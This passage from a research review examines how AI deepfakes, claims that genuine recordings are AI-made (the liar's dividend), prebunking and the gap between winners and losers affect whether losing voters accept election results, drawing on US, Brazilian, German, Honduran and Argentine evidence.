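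These experiments all measured belief in videos or trust in news, and none tested whether doubting a video leads people to doubt an election result. Someone can doubt a clip of Romney without doubting a vote count. But the two kinds of doubt are connected, because officials use recordings and documents to answer claims of fraud, and a losing candidate can exploit people's doubts by calling that evidence fake even when it is real.

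### Believing that other voters were fooled

A losing voter who thinks AI fooled other voters may still accept that the count was accurate. They object instead that the ballots, though real, did not express what people would have wanted if nobody had lied to them.

For *The presumed influence of election misinformation on others reduces our own satisfaction* (2021), Nisbet, Mortenson and Li surveyed 2,474 Americans in March 2020, during the Democratic primaries. They asked respondents how much they thought false or misleading news influenced them and how much it influenced other voters. The more people thought it influenced others relative to themselves, the less satisfied they were with American electoral democracy. This held for Democrats, Republicans and independents. The link was modest, accounting for just under 5 percent of the variation in satisfaction.

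Nisbet and colleagues explain the link through procedural justice, the idea that people will accept a decision they dislike if they think the procedure was fair. An election doesn't look fair if lies swayed the other voters. Losers who comply out of a sense of duty then no longer have that reason to comply.

The survey can't establish that the belief caused the dissatisfaction. People who are unhappy with democracy for other reasons may be quick to assume that their fellow citizens are gullible. The satisfaction score combined three questions, about how democratic US politics was, how the 2020 electoral process was going and how well democracy was working. None was about the vote count, and the survey took place in March 2020, before the general election, so it couldn't measure whether the losing side accepted the result.

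Northwestern University's *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy* describes a stronger test by Mortenson, Nisbet and Garrett (2026). They surveyed the same Americans eight times around the 2020 presidential election. When a person came to see misinformation as more widespread, or as more persuasive to others, that person's satisfaction with democracy fell. Because the study compared people with their own earlier answers, the result can't be explained by some respondents being gloomier than others about everything. However, people could have become dissatisfied with democracy first and blamed misinformation afterwards.

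This research is hard to apply to losers because the link between satisfaction and thinking that others were persuaded appeared among liberals and moderates, but not among conservatives, whose side lost in 2020. If the belief that AI or anything else had fooled other voters were a main reason for refusing to accept defeat, the link should also have appeared among conservatives. More likely, many conservatives who rejected the 2020 result were thinking about problems with the count, such as fraudulent ballots and rigged machines.

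The partisan difference has since widened. In surveys that Mortenson and colleagues cite, the share of Democrats who called false information online a major threat to the country rose from 75 percent in 2022 to 80 percent in 2025, while the Republican share fell from 63 to 61 percent. Based on these figures, Democrats would be more likely than Republicans to blame a future defeat on deceived voters.

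Voters would probably overestimate how many people AI fakes had deceived. *Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It* reports that people overestimate how widely others believe false statements, but not true ones. Media literacy tips reduced people's own belief in false claims and their estimate of how many others believed them by about the same amount. So a campaign that teaches people to spot falsehoods might also make them see others as less gullible.

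### What happens when people hear about AI deception

Telling people that campaigns use AI to deceive voters could make them think elections are unfair. Jungherr and colleagues tested this in June 2024 with 1,985 Americans. One group read about campaigns using AI for deception, another read about campaigns using it for operations, and a third read about campaigns using it for outreach. A control group read nothing.

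People who read about deception were more worried than everyone else and more likely to say that campaigns had broken a norm. They more often felt they were losing control over their lives, and 38 percent of them supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 29 percent of the control group. But their view of how fair elections were did not measurably change. People who read about operations or outreach reacted less strongly to the campaigns, and their view of election fairness did not measurably change either.

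That is only partly reassuring. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a drop smaller than about a fifth of the normal spread in people's answers. Participants read one short text, while real voters may hear about AI deception every day for months, and Jungherr and colleagues warn that repeated exposure might gradually wear down confidence. People in June also have no defeat to explain, so a voter who says then that deepfakes don't make elections unfair might say the opposite in November, after their candidate loses.

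A further experiment, with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, tested whether voters punish parties for using AI deceptively. Participants read that candidates from one of the two main parties had done so. Partisans disapproved of such conduct even in their own party, but the offending party's rating did not fall measurably in any group, including its opponents. A party that expects no penalty has little reason to avoid deception, and each unpunished deception gives the next loser a real grievance.

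The tone of a warning may matter too. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024), an alarmist text about disinformation increased support for heavy restrictions on online speech. A balanced text lowered people's sense of threat and did not increase support for such restrictions. People who saw a greater threat were also less satisfied with democracy, though that is only a correlation.

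Results from Mortenson, Nisbet and Garrett suggest that officials can't reassure voters simply by telling them that fakes are rare and seldom change minds. Shortly before the 2022 midterms, they showed people messages about online misinformation and compared them with a group that saw none. Northwestern University reports that people who saw the messages were less satisfied with democracy, whether the messages described misinformation as highly influential or as relatively rare. The message that called it both rare and unpersuasive lowered satisfaction at least as much as the alarming ones. Readers also rated that message as less credible than the others, so they may have been reacting against a claim that contradicted years of news coverage. Perhaps any mention of misinformation also reminds people of what they dislike about politics.

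Neither experiment tested whether people took the warning as evidence that a particular election had been corrupted. That idea is plausible but still close to a guess.

### Explaining how elections are protected

Prebunking means explaining a false claim, or the safeguards against what it alleges, before people hear the claim. Explaining the safeguards gives voters a reason to trust the count, which a warning about deepfakes does not. For example, a voter who learns that election offices must use certified voting systems has grounds to doubt a rumour about rigged machines.

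*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) tested such messages in the United States and Brazil. In the three weeks before the 2022 US midterms, 3,772 people each read five short articles. One group read about the safeguards for mail ballots, drop boxes, voting systems and voter rolls, in articles adapted from the website of the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Another read about Republican judges, governors and officials who had affirmed that Joe Biden won in 2020. A comparison group read about topics such as cooking sauces and hiking.

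The Brazilian experiment took place in February 2023, weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Congress. The 2,949 participants read about safeguards that the electoral court described, about Bolsonaro allies and independent observers who affirmed his defeat, or about something unrelated to politics.

| Share who agreed | Comparison group | Read statements by the loser's allies | Read about safeguards |
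|---|---|---|---|
| US: Biden rightfully won in 2020 | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| US, Republicans only | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| Brazil: confident in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Brazil, the third who liked Bolsonaro most | 20.0% | 28.5% | 28.2% |

The gains were larger than average among Republicans and slightly larger among Bolsonaro's admirers in Brazil, the two groups one might expect to be hardest to persuade. But most Republicans still would not say that Biden had rightfully won, and more than two-thirds of Bolsonaro's warmest supporters still lacked confidence in the election. In the United States, the Republican officials' statements did more to convince people that Biden had won than explanations of the safeguards did. Among Republicans, the statements raised acceptance of his win by 11 points and the explanations raised it by 6. In Brazil, the two kinds of message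 raised confidence in the 2022 election by about the same amount, but explaining the safeguards worked better across a wider set of questions, which also covered how common fraud was and how many seats it decided.

It is less clear how long the effects lasted. Carey and colleagues surveyed the Brazilian participants only once, but they questioned the Americans again in December 2022 and January 2023. By then, most effects of the Republican officials' statements were too small to detect. In December, people who had read about safeguards still believed 2020 had involved less fraud than the comparison group believed. The remaining detectable effects were on beliefs about fraud, and no longer on whether Biden had rightfully won. Only 54 percent of the original participants were left by January, and the later estimates did not differ measurably from the first ones, so it is hard to tell whether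 the effects faded or the measurements were noisy.

A third experiment, in the United States in January 2023, tested whether prebunking needs a warning. Both versions of the message explained the safeguards, but one first told readers that politically motivated groups were using misleading tactics to confuse voters. The message improved five of six measures of confidence and perceived fraud without this warning, but had no detectable benefit on any of them with it. The difference between the two versions was statistically clear on only one measure, so this is weak evidence that the warning does harm, but there was no sign that it helped. Among Republicans, the warning also made the message less effective at correcting false claims about elections. In the comparison group, 41 percent of Republicans believed the false claims that the researchers asked about, compared with 24 percent of those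 who saw the message with the warning and 20 percent of those who saw it without.

This large change in factual beliefs hardly affected confidence in the 2022 midterms, which had just taken place. About 87 percent of people in all three groups were confident in that election. Many were already at the top of the scale, so their ratings could not rise, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people who learn the facts will trust the outcome.

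The question about Biden comes closest to measuring whether people accept an actual result. But participants answered it almost two years after the election, when there was no longer a transfer of power to resist. Agreeing with a survey statement then is much easier than accepting defeat on election night. The US articles also dealt with ballots, voting systems and voter rolls, not with AI. Explaining how officials secure drop boxes doesn't address a voter's belief that deepfakes misled other voters.

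Other research supports the general approach. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (2024), a review of nine kinds of intervention, concludes that corrections before or after a false claim generally work and do not make people distrust true information. Ternovski and colleagues found otherwise for general warnings about deepfakes, perhaps because a correction tells people which claim is false, while a general warning leaves them to suspect everything. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) suggests that the benefits last longer than Carey and colleagues found. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* describes an AI system that generates prebunking articles, which reduced the loss of confidence caused by election rumours.

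Getting people to read the messages may be harder than writing them. Carey and colleagues kept participants on each article for at least ten seconds and quizzed them about it afterwards. Outside a survey, most Trump supporters encountered little online content of any kind about election fraud around the 2020 and 2022 elections, according to Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues in *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*. Corrections posted online would therefore miss many of the people they are meant for.

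Messages that rely on a politician's word can also go out of date. One of the Bolsonaro allies in the Brazilian articles was his son Flávio, who lost a presidential election in October 2026 and refused to concede that night. Carey and colleagues point out that facts about procedures last longer. But someone has to publish them, and CISA, whose website supplied the American articles, no longer helps states respond to election misinformation. That leaves more of the explaining to state and local officials.

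## How real evidence gets dismissed as AI-made

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake. The law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) coined the term in *Deep Fakes*. They reasoned that once people know how convincing a fake video can be, someone caught on a real video can call it a deepfake and expect to be taken seriously. The dividend should therefore grow as campaigns to educate the public about deepfakes succeed.

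*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes two ways a politician can benefit from falsely calling real evidence fake. The first is to create uncertainty. When pictures spread of police violence during Catalonia's 2017 independence referendum, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen fake photos from 2012 and urged patience. He didn't have to show that any particular picture was fake. The second is to rally supporters against an enemy. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, accused his opponents of releasing "phony" tapes of him to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony, although experts had confirmed that the tapes were real.

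Neither man needed AI to make this excuse. It is more plausible today, and Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much more.

### How much a denial should count

Bayes' rule describes how new information should change a belief. For a recording that the accused person denies, the rule is:

odds that it is real after the denial = odds before the denial × P(denial if real) / P(denial if fake)

Odds of 19 to 1 mean that 19 such recordings are real for every fake. P(denial if real) is the chance that the accused would deny a genuine recording, and P(denial if fake) is the chance that they would deny a fake one.

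If everyone denies every recording, real or fake, a denial is not evidence either way. Only the share of fakes among such recordings matters. If 1 in 20 is fake, listeners should be 95 percent sure that a genuine recording is real. If 1 in 3 is fake, they should be only 67 percent sure. The guilty person benefits from this extra doubt, which comes from fakes that other people made.

A denial is evidence that a recording is fake only if guilty people sometimes confess. The table shows how confident a listener should be that a recording is real, assuming an innocent person would always deny it.

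| What the listener thinks a guilty person would do | 1 in 20 is fake | 1 in 3 is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Always deny it | 95% | 67% |
| Deny it half the time | 90% | 50% |
| Deny it one time in five | 79% | 29% |

A politician who talks about how easy it is to fake things is trying to make listeners think fakes are more likely. A call for supporters to rally works mainly on people who trust the politician to confess if guilty. It can also convince them that the other side makes a lot of fakes. Opponents lack that trust, so a denial should hardly move them.

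Whether a listener dismisses a real recording as AI-made depends on what share of recordings of that kind they believe are fake. A clip that a rival party leaks a month before an election deserves more suspicion than one from a televised debate.

Some of this doubt is healthy. If a third of such recordings are fake, a public that is 95 percent sure each one is real will condemn many innocent people. But the same doubt also protects the guilty. A court that thought a recording was 67 percent likely to be real would not use it to convict an official of rigging a count, even though most people who heard it would think the official did it.

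### False denials in front of American voters

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real incident in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was still in office or running for it. Most participants read about the incident, but in two of the experiments some watched the video instead.

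In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or falsely called the story misinformation (or, for a video, a deepfake). The researchers invented two versions of this false claim, one that played on uncertainty about what is true and one that blamed political opponents.

The lie worked well against written reports. Across the four experiments, it raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations in the uncertainty version and 0.21 in the version that blamed opponents. A standard deviation measures the typical spread in people's answers, and political psychologists call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a denial.

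Dismissing real evidence as fake mostly failed when the evidence was video. Appealing to uncertainty about what was true had no detectable effect in either experiment. Blaming opponents had no measurable effect in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022.

Schiff and colleagues cannot say which of several changes explains that one success. The share of people who said they had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 percent to 8 percent by the later experiment. The midterm elections had also just taken place, which may have strengthened party loyalties, and the researchers recruited participants differently for the two experiments. The wording could explain part of the gap between text and video, because "this video is a deepfake" implies more strongly than "this story is false" that somebody made a deliberate effort to fake it.

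The results fit the Bayesian account only partly. Blaming opponents raised support most among members of the politician's own party, by 0.28 standard deviations, as one would expect if they trusted the politician. But it also raised support by 0.17 among members of the other party, who should have expected a denial whether or not the scandal was true. The first experiments also did not find that denials made people stop believing the scandal. A difference appeared only in the last experiment, when the researchers asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words. After no response, 44 percent believed the politician had, compared with 35 or 36 percent after a denial. Schiff and colleagues suggest that a denial may also win support in other ways, for example by making a politician look willing to take on the media.

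The remaining experiment compared the uncertainty version with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. All 2,996 participants read about the scandal rather than watching it. The misinformation claim earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a gap small enough to be chance. At least against text, claiming misinformation may work little better than the plain lies politicians told about scandals long before deepfakes.

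General trust in the media was not measurably lower when a politician called a story fake than when the politician stayed silent. Trust was already low, with only 23 to 33 percent of people who saw no response saying they trusted the media. It was 0.12 standard deviations lower when the politician called the story misinformation than when the politician apologized, perhaps because an apology confirms that the reporters got the story right.

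### A German experiment with genuine video

A later experiment seems to contradict the finding on video. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in a German sample a real clip of an American politician slurring a speech. Each participant saw either Dade Phelan, then speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a state representative in Connecticut. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk, then gave them an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

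People who read the deepfake claim rated Phelan's leadership ability at 4.39 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.97 after the apology. For Comey, the ratings were 4.07 and 3.01. That is a difference of about one standard deviation, far larger than any Schiff and colleagues found. The deepfake claim also made people more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

Much of the contrast with the American results comes from the comparison group. Schiff and colleagues compared claiming that a video was a deepfake with staying silent, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with apologising. Apologising for being drunk at work means admitting to something that makes a person look like a poor leader. The German experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of the lie from the harm of the apology, and Grohmann and colleagues acknowledge that a group that saw no response would have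 been useful.

The clips and audiences also differed. The American participants watched politicians say offensive things in plain words. Slurred speech is more ambiguous because a viewer can easily attribute it to illness or a bad edit. Grohmann and colleagues point out that half of the American videos were somewhat familiar to viewers, which may have made those videos harder to dismiss. The German participants, most of them students, had no party loyalties at stake and could not vote for either politician.

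Doubt about the video was probably not the main reason for the higher ratings. The researchers estimated that it accounted for about a sixth of the difference, and even that estimate rests on a correlation. As in the American experiments, a denial seems to help a politician not only by changing what people believe about the evidence, but in other ways too.

The most worrying result is that people were unsure whether the Phelan clip was real even after he apologized and accepted that it was. They rated the likelihood that someone had manipulated it at 4.09, on a scale where 4 meant undecided, although no one had yet lied to them about the footage. The figure for Comey was 3.32.

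The American video results are also old, since the last of those experiments took place in November 2022, before anyone could generate a realistic video by typing a sentence. The two studies suggest that genuine video was fairly hard to dismiss as fake in 2021 and is easier to dismiss now, but they don't show how much easier. A better test would show voters a clip of their own representative and compare their reactions when the representative calls it a deepfake, says nothing, simply denies it or apologizes.

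Neither team followed the false denial with a fact-check, so their results do not show how much of the benefit a fact-check would remove. Grohmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm done by deepfakes, but persuading people that a real recording is authentic is a different task.

Bayes' rule suggests that whether a fact-check can restore belief in a genuine recording depends on whether people trust the fact-checker. Suppose a fact-checker confirms nine in ten genuine recordings and mistakenly confirms one in ten fakes. Confirmation then raises a listener's belief that the recording is real from 67 percent to about 95, which restores the lost confidence. A listener who thinks the fact-checker would back the recording whether or not it was real stays at 67. Confirmations, like other corrections, also fail to reach many people. Chesney and Citron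 describe a study of Facebook users in which those who had read fake news almost never read a fact-check that might have debunked it.

### The Honduran recordings of 2025

Honduras held a general election on November 30, 2025, overseen by a National Electoral Council with one member from each of the three main parties. A month earlier, the attorney general, Johel Zelaya, announced that he was investigating the National Party's member, Cossette López, for plotting to manipulate the results. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), Zelaya cited an audio recording, and López replied that someone had manipulated it. President Xiomara Castro of the governing Libre party spoke of a "criminal conspiracy".

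The recordings came from Marlon Ochoa, Libre's member of the council. They supposedly captured López talking with the National Party's leader in Congress and an unidentified military officer. Progressive International (2025), a left-wing network, reports that in one of them López allegedly said it was important to announce that the Liberal candidate, Salvador Nasralla, was winning, and not Libre's Rixi Moncada. According to CEPR, a left-leaning Washington think tank that sent observers, the opposition claimed AI had generated the recordings. That is a stronger claim than saying someone manipulated them, because an editor can also mislead listeners by cutting up real speech.

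Those who have judged the recordings disagree. Prosecutors declared their "certainty about the authenticity of the files", according to MercoPress' *Foul play in Honduran elections feared* (2025), and said they relied on their own experts. An international company had also analysed the audio, reportedly at Libre's request, but the prosecutors said its findings did not bind them. Zelaya was an ally of the president, so his office's certainty is not independent confirmation. But the EU Election Observation Mission's *Honduras 2025 Final Report* calls the evidence for the alleged plot "dubious" and describes Ochoa's complaint as an attempt to discredit his colleague. That judgment covers the whole accusation and doesn't establish that AI made the voices.

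The courts have not settled whether the recordings are real either, and none of the legal steps described here depended on that question. López brought a case against Ochoa over his public statements about the recordings. *Cossette López anuncia recurso contra cierre de querella presentada contra Marlon Ochoa* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that a court closed it in November 2026 because it had been inactive for more than three months. López said she would appeal. By early December she was complaining that a document in the case had disappeared, and she expected a ruling on December 10, according to *Cossette López denuncia desaparición de documento en querella contra Marlon Ochoa* (La Prensa, 2026). In López's separate case against Zelaya, a judge refused to annul the proceedings, according to *Rechazan nulidad en querella de Cossette López contra Johel Zelaya* (Ortega, 2026).

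Honduras therefore can't count as a proven case of the liar's dividend. López and her allies may have benefited from a lie if the recordings are genuine, but she told the truth if they are fake. Voters had good reason to consider both possibilities, because the EU observers found sophisticated deepfakes of candidates, institutional figures and journalists circulating during the campaign.

Even a genuine recording of people plotting would not show that they had changed the count. The National Party's candidate, Nasry Asfura, beat Nasralla by about 27,000 votes, and Moncada came third with 19 percent. Both losers alleged fraud, but CEPR's statistical analysis found no evidence of it in the presidential race, although it could not determine how much the many errors in the results data mattered. According to the EU observers, domestic observers who checked a sample of polling stations also helped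 dispel the allegations. When Moncada and Castro called for the election to be annulled, they cited system outages, inconsistent tally sheets, faulty voter identification and US interference. CEPR does not list the recordings among their grounds.

### Disputed recordings in 2026

In 2026 another set of Honduran recordings, known as Hondurasgate, led to a different argument about authenticity. Criterio.hn's *Hondurasgate* (2026) says they point to an alleged plan by the United States and Israel to destabilise left-wing governments in Latin America, with former president Juan Orlando Hernández as go-between. The publishers cited an analysis by the voice-analysis company Phonexia, which found it highly probable that the voices were human. Drop Site News' *Hondurasgate* reported that key files were authentic "with moderate confidence".

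A private client then asked a Spanish laboratory to examine two of the files. Graudio Forensics' *Informe pericial de Autenticidad e Integridad de audio* (2026) put the probability of an AI-made voice at 76 percent for one and 72 percent for the other. The laboratory also found 64 cuts in the first file. But its analysts had only copies downloaded from YouTube and cautioned that nobody could reach a definite conclusion without the original files and the recording device.

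None of these findings proves that the recordings are genuine or fake. The cuts show that someone edited the first file, but genuine speech can be edited as easily as artificial speech. The 76 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same methods flag genuine speech that has been uploaded to YouTube. Listeners can cite Phonexia to defend the recordings or Graudio to dismiss them, depending on what they want to believe.

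A corruption dispute in Argentina shows how a court can respond when evidence is dismissed as AI-made. Leaked recordings mention alleged bribes of 3 percent on the national disability agency's purchases of expensive medicines. The agency's former director, Diego Spagnuolo, says the recordings are false. President Javier Milei said they were fabricated with AI, while witnesses corroborated them, according to Particle.news' *Milei Calls ANDIS Kickback Audios ‘AI Gossip,’ Defends His Sister*, a summary of press reports. El Día's *Causa Andis* reports that a federal judge ordered the National Gendarmerie to test the recordings' authenticity, integrity and origin. The order does not show which side is right, but it has someone other than the accused and the accusers examine the recordings.

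### What a losing candidate could gain

A losing candidate could hide misconduct by falsely claiming that the evidence is AI-made. Suppose someone records a defeated candidate asking an official to change the vote totals, and the candidate calls the recording a deepfake. The experiments come fairly close to this, since they tested whether politicians could escape blame for their own behaviour. But they used offensive remarks and slurred speeches, which are minor compared with an attempt to steal an election, and supporters may be more or less forgiving when the stakes are that high. The timing would probably help the candidate, since the one American experiment in which a deepfake claim worked against video took place just after an election.

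A losing candidate could also use such a claim to dismiss proof of a fair count, for example by saying that AI made an election office's genuine footage of an orderly counting hall. Neither study tested this. The politicians in the experiments were defending themselves, whereas this candidate would be attacking officials' evidence about their own work. The experiments also measured support for a politician or belief in a scandal, and a candidate could do well on both measures without persuading anyone that the count was false. The closest evidence comes from Ternovski and colleagues, who found that a warning about deepfakes made people doubt a genuine clip of Mitt Romney, but nobody in that experiment had just lost an election.

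Dismissing proof of a fair count may be harder than hiding misconduct, because a count leaves more than one kind of evidence. Suppose a supporter of the loser thinks that each of three recordings has a 1 in 3 chance of being fake. If the recordings come from unrelated sources, the chance that all three are fake is only 1 in 27. If the supporter thinks the election office made all three, so that either all are fake or none are, the chance is still 1 in 3. A single clip from the loser's own observers might therefore do much more to convince that person than additional footage from the office.

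Officials can also offer evidence other than recordings. In Honduras, the parties had access to the results from individual polling stations. Nasralla still alleged "monumental fraud", but he claimed that the transmitted figures did not match the tally sheets his party had collected, and people can check that claim sheet by sheet.

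## What makes losing voters accept or reject a result

A candidate who alleges fraud needs voters to believe it, and few of them will compare tally sheets themselves. Most people learn how an election went from the news, friends and politicians they already trust. Survey researchers measure voters' conclusions with the winner-loser gap, the difference in trust or satisfaction between voters whose side won and those whose side lost.

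After almost any election, losing voters trust the result less than winning voters do. In NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026), Thad Kousser, who helps direct an election research centre at UC San Diego, compares this to asking people after an overtime basketball game whether they trust the referees. He says trust would ideally move by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Among Republicans, it moved by 30 points between 2024 and 2026.

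### Three defeats and three levels of trust

Losing affects trust differently from one election to another. After Donald Trump's defeat in 2020, 22 percent of Republicans had confidence in the nationwide vote count, according to MIT polling that NPR cites. After the Democrats lost in 2024, 77 percent of them trusted the count, compared with 82 percent of the winning Republicans, according to The Daily Beast's *Voter Trust in Elections Nosedives as Trump Ramps Up Attacks*. After the Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November 2026, 52 percent of them trusted the count.

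The way officials run elections changed far less. After the 2024 vote, Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, said his state had essentially the same staff, rules and systems as in 2020, yet people saw the two races very differently. He concluded that "the age of election denialism is, for all intents and purposes, dead" (Connecticut Public, 2024). Two years later, nearly half of Republicans again would not say that they trusted the count.

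Much of the fall in Republican trust came before the defeat. The Center for Transparent and Trusted Elections (2026), which Kousser helps direct, surveyed 11,406 eligible voters between December 19, 2025 and January 12, 2026, and found that Republican trust had already dropped from 82 to 65 percent. So 17 of the 30 points were lost while Trump was president and before anyone had voted in the midterms. The remaining 13-point drop is close to the swing that Kousser considers healthy. This split is rough, because the January survey asked about a future count and the November survey about one that had just taken place, but it suggests that Republican doubts in November were only partly a reaction to losing.

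Trust fell among other voters over the same year, by 13 points among Democrats and 16 among independents, according to UC San Diego's *Trust in Elections Declines across Party Lines Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Confidence in the fairness and accuracy of elections is lower* (2026) found no gap between the parties in July, when 55 percent of Americans expected fair and accurate midterms, but a gap opened in November when one side won.

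The best evidence on how the gap in confidence between the parties opened comes from a survey that interviewed the same 1,222 Americans in the last week of October and again between November 7 and 16. States United Democracy Center, an organisation that supports state election officials, ran it with the polling firm YouGov. The Center's *Survey*, published in December 2026, reports that the share of Democrats who were completely or fairly confident that elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56 to 73 percent. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34 to 39 percent. Independents' confidence barely changed.

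So the gap widened mainly because the winners became more trusting. An alarmingly wide gap can open even if no losers lose trust, so losers' consent depends on how much trust the losers have left. The Republican change was also small. If about 400 of the 1,222 people were Republicans, a net 20 of them became doubters, and the true change could easily have been a few points larger or smaller.

Winning may not explain all of the rise in Democrats' confidence either. NPR reports that many Democrats and independents had feared federal interference at polling places, which did not happen. A voter who expected armed agents at the polls and saw none has a good reason to feel more confident, whoever wins. But if such relief were the main cause, independents in the States United panel should have become more confident too.

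### Why the same voters give different answers

Depending on the survey, either four in five Republican voters or fewer than half had confidence in the count after the midterms. Pew Research Center surveyed 7,692 voters between November 9 and 15. Van Green (2026), in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, reports that 81 percent of those who backed Republican candidates were confident in the count of their own vote. A local news report, *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026), gives the results for the other questions.

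| Share of voters who thought that | Backed a Democrat for the House | Backed a Republican for the House | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| officials counted their own ballot accurately | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| the nationwide count of polling-place ballots was accurate | 97% | 76% | 21 points |
| officials ran the elections well nationwide | 97% | 63% | 34 points |
| the nationwide count of mail ballots was accurate | 94% | 44% | 50 points |

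In the UC San Diego poll that NPR reported, 52 percent of Republicans trusted the count, and fewer than half called the midterms "free and fair". Pew's figures are not strictly comparable, because they are for people who voted for a Republican House candidate and include everyone who was at least "somewhat" confident.

Distance partly explains why voters doubt a result. Voters mark their own ballots and may know the people who run the polling station, but they rely on others for information about ballots in other states. In Pew's survey, 94 percent of voters said that officials had run the elections well in their own community, and 83 percent said the same of the country as a whole. Every ballot is cast in someone's community, so most of this extra doubt must concern places the doubters have never seen. A person can reasonably think that the count was honest at home and crooked in a few large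 cities, which in a close race would be enough to change the result.

The questions also concern different kinds of wrongdoing. A voter who believes that many noncitizens voted may accept that the ballots were counted accurately and still think that the wrong side won. After Trump won the 2024 election, a narrow majority of his voters told Pew that they were not confident that officials had kept ineligible people from voting, according to Connecticut Public. They had this doubt even though the victory had made them more confident in the count.

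Distrust of mail ballots follows much the same pattern. Only 41 percent of Republican voters trusted the mail count after the 2022 midterms, when their party won the House but not the Senate, and 44 percent did after its sweeping defeat in 2026. Because that trust hardly changed, the 50-point difference in the last row of the table reflects a standing disagreement between the parties more than a reaction to losing. Among people who voted by mail, 91 percent were confident in the count of their own vote, compared with 90 percent of people who voted in person, although Democrats may make up more of the mail voters.

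"Free and fair" is the broadest of these phrases. It covers how politicians drew the districts, who could vote and what the campaigns told people, as well as the count. The Center for Transparent and Trusted Elections found that only 27 percent of Democrats, 21 percent of independents and 35 percent of Republicans trusted that district lines fairly reflect what voters want. Someone who thinks that AI-made ads fooled their neighbours could trust every tally and still answer that the election was not fair. Questions about the count would miss this concern, while the "free and fair" question would group it with concerns about district maps.

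None of the questions asks whether losers will obey the result. The closest evidence comes from *In Wake of Democrats' Midterm Victory* (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, 2026), which reports that 53 percent of Republicans wanted Trump to work with Democratic leaders in Congress even if it disappointed his own voters, up from 37 percent in January. It also reports that 72 percent expected him to fail to get his programmes passed over the next two years. People who answer this way assume that the new Congress will sit and that its votes will count. That fits the experiment by Blais, Bol and Plescia described earlier, in which Germans found most of the invented results unacceptable but leaned towards protest against far fewer.

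### Honest elections, repeated defeats and disliked winners

Losers' reactions also vary between countries, partly because elections differ in quality. *Winning, Losing, and the Quality of Democracy*, by Nadeau, Daoust and Dassonneville, compares satisfaction with democracy across many countries and finds a smaller gap between winners and losers where electoral democracy works better. Mauk's *Electoral integrity matters* also finds that the effect of losing on political trust depends on whether the election was free and fair.

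Both results make sense if losers notice how officials treat them. Voters have reason to be bitter when their party loses a crooked election, because it doesn't have the fair chance of winning the next one that it would have if elections were honest. But the countries with the best elections also tend to be richer and to have had more changes of government, and comparisons across countries cannot fully separate these influences. In the American figures, trust also changes a lot while the quality of elections stays roughly the same. Improving an election office will probably raise trust over decades, but it does little to counter a rumour in the week of the count.

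The theory of self-interested losers described earlier implies that repeated defeat should be harder to accept than a single defeat. Each loss is evidence about p, the chance of winning next time, and a party that has lost four elections in a row may reasonably wonder whether it can win at all. It may also find it easier to believe that somebody is cheating than that most voters dislike it. The 2026 midterms can't test this, because the Republicans had won the presidency and Congress only two years before. They also can't show what AI would add to the effect of repeated defeat. Losers would find a long run of defeats much harder to accept if the winner always seemed to have the better technology.

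Hostility towards the winner makes losing worse. In the same model, a party places a higher value, v_L, on life in opposition if it expects its opponents to govern moderately than if it expects persecution. Hostility therefore differs from suspicion, because it could lead even voters who trust the count to resist the result. Pew's figures on compromise may indicate how quickly such attitudes can change. Republicans became more willing to see Trump bargain once the Democrats had real power, but the share of Democrats who wanted their leaders to stand up to Trump was still 72 percent, down from 82 percent in January. People can become more willing to compromise without feeling warmer towards the other side, though, and some of those Republicans may simply have concluded that their side had no other way to pass anything.

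### What leaders' claims do

Politicians can lower their own supporters' trust in elections by alleging fraud without evidence. Berlinski and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, a survey experiment run after the 2018 midterms, when several prominent Republicans had alleged fraud. People who read such allegations had less confidence in elections than people who did not. The effect was concentrated among Republicans and people who approved of Trump. Adding corrections from mainstream sources did not measurably restore confidence.

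Clayton and colleagues came closer to what voters experience in a real campaign. In *Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms*, they followed people through part of the 2020 presidential race and showed some of them a series of Trump's statements attacking the election's legitimacy. Among people who approved of Trump's performance as president, the statements lowered trust in elections and increased belief that the 2020 election was rigged. They did not measurably change people's general support for democracy or for political violence.

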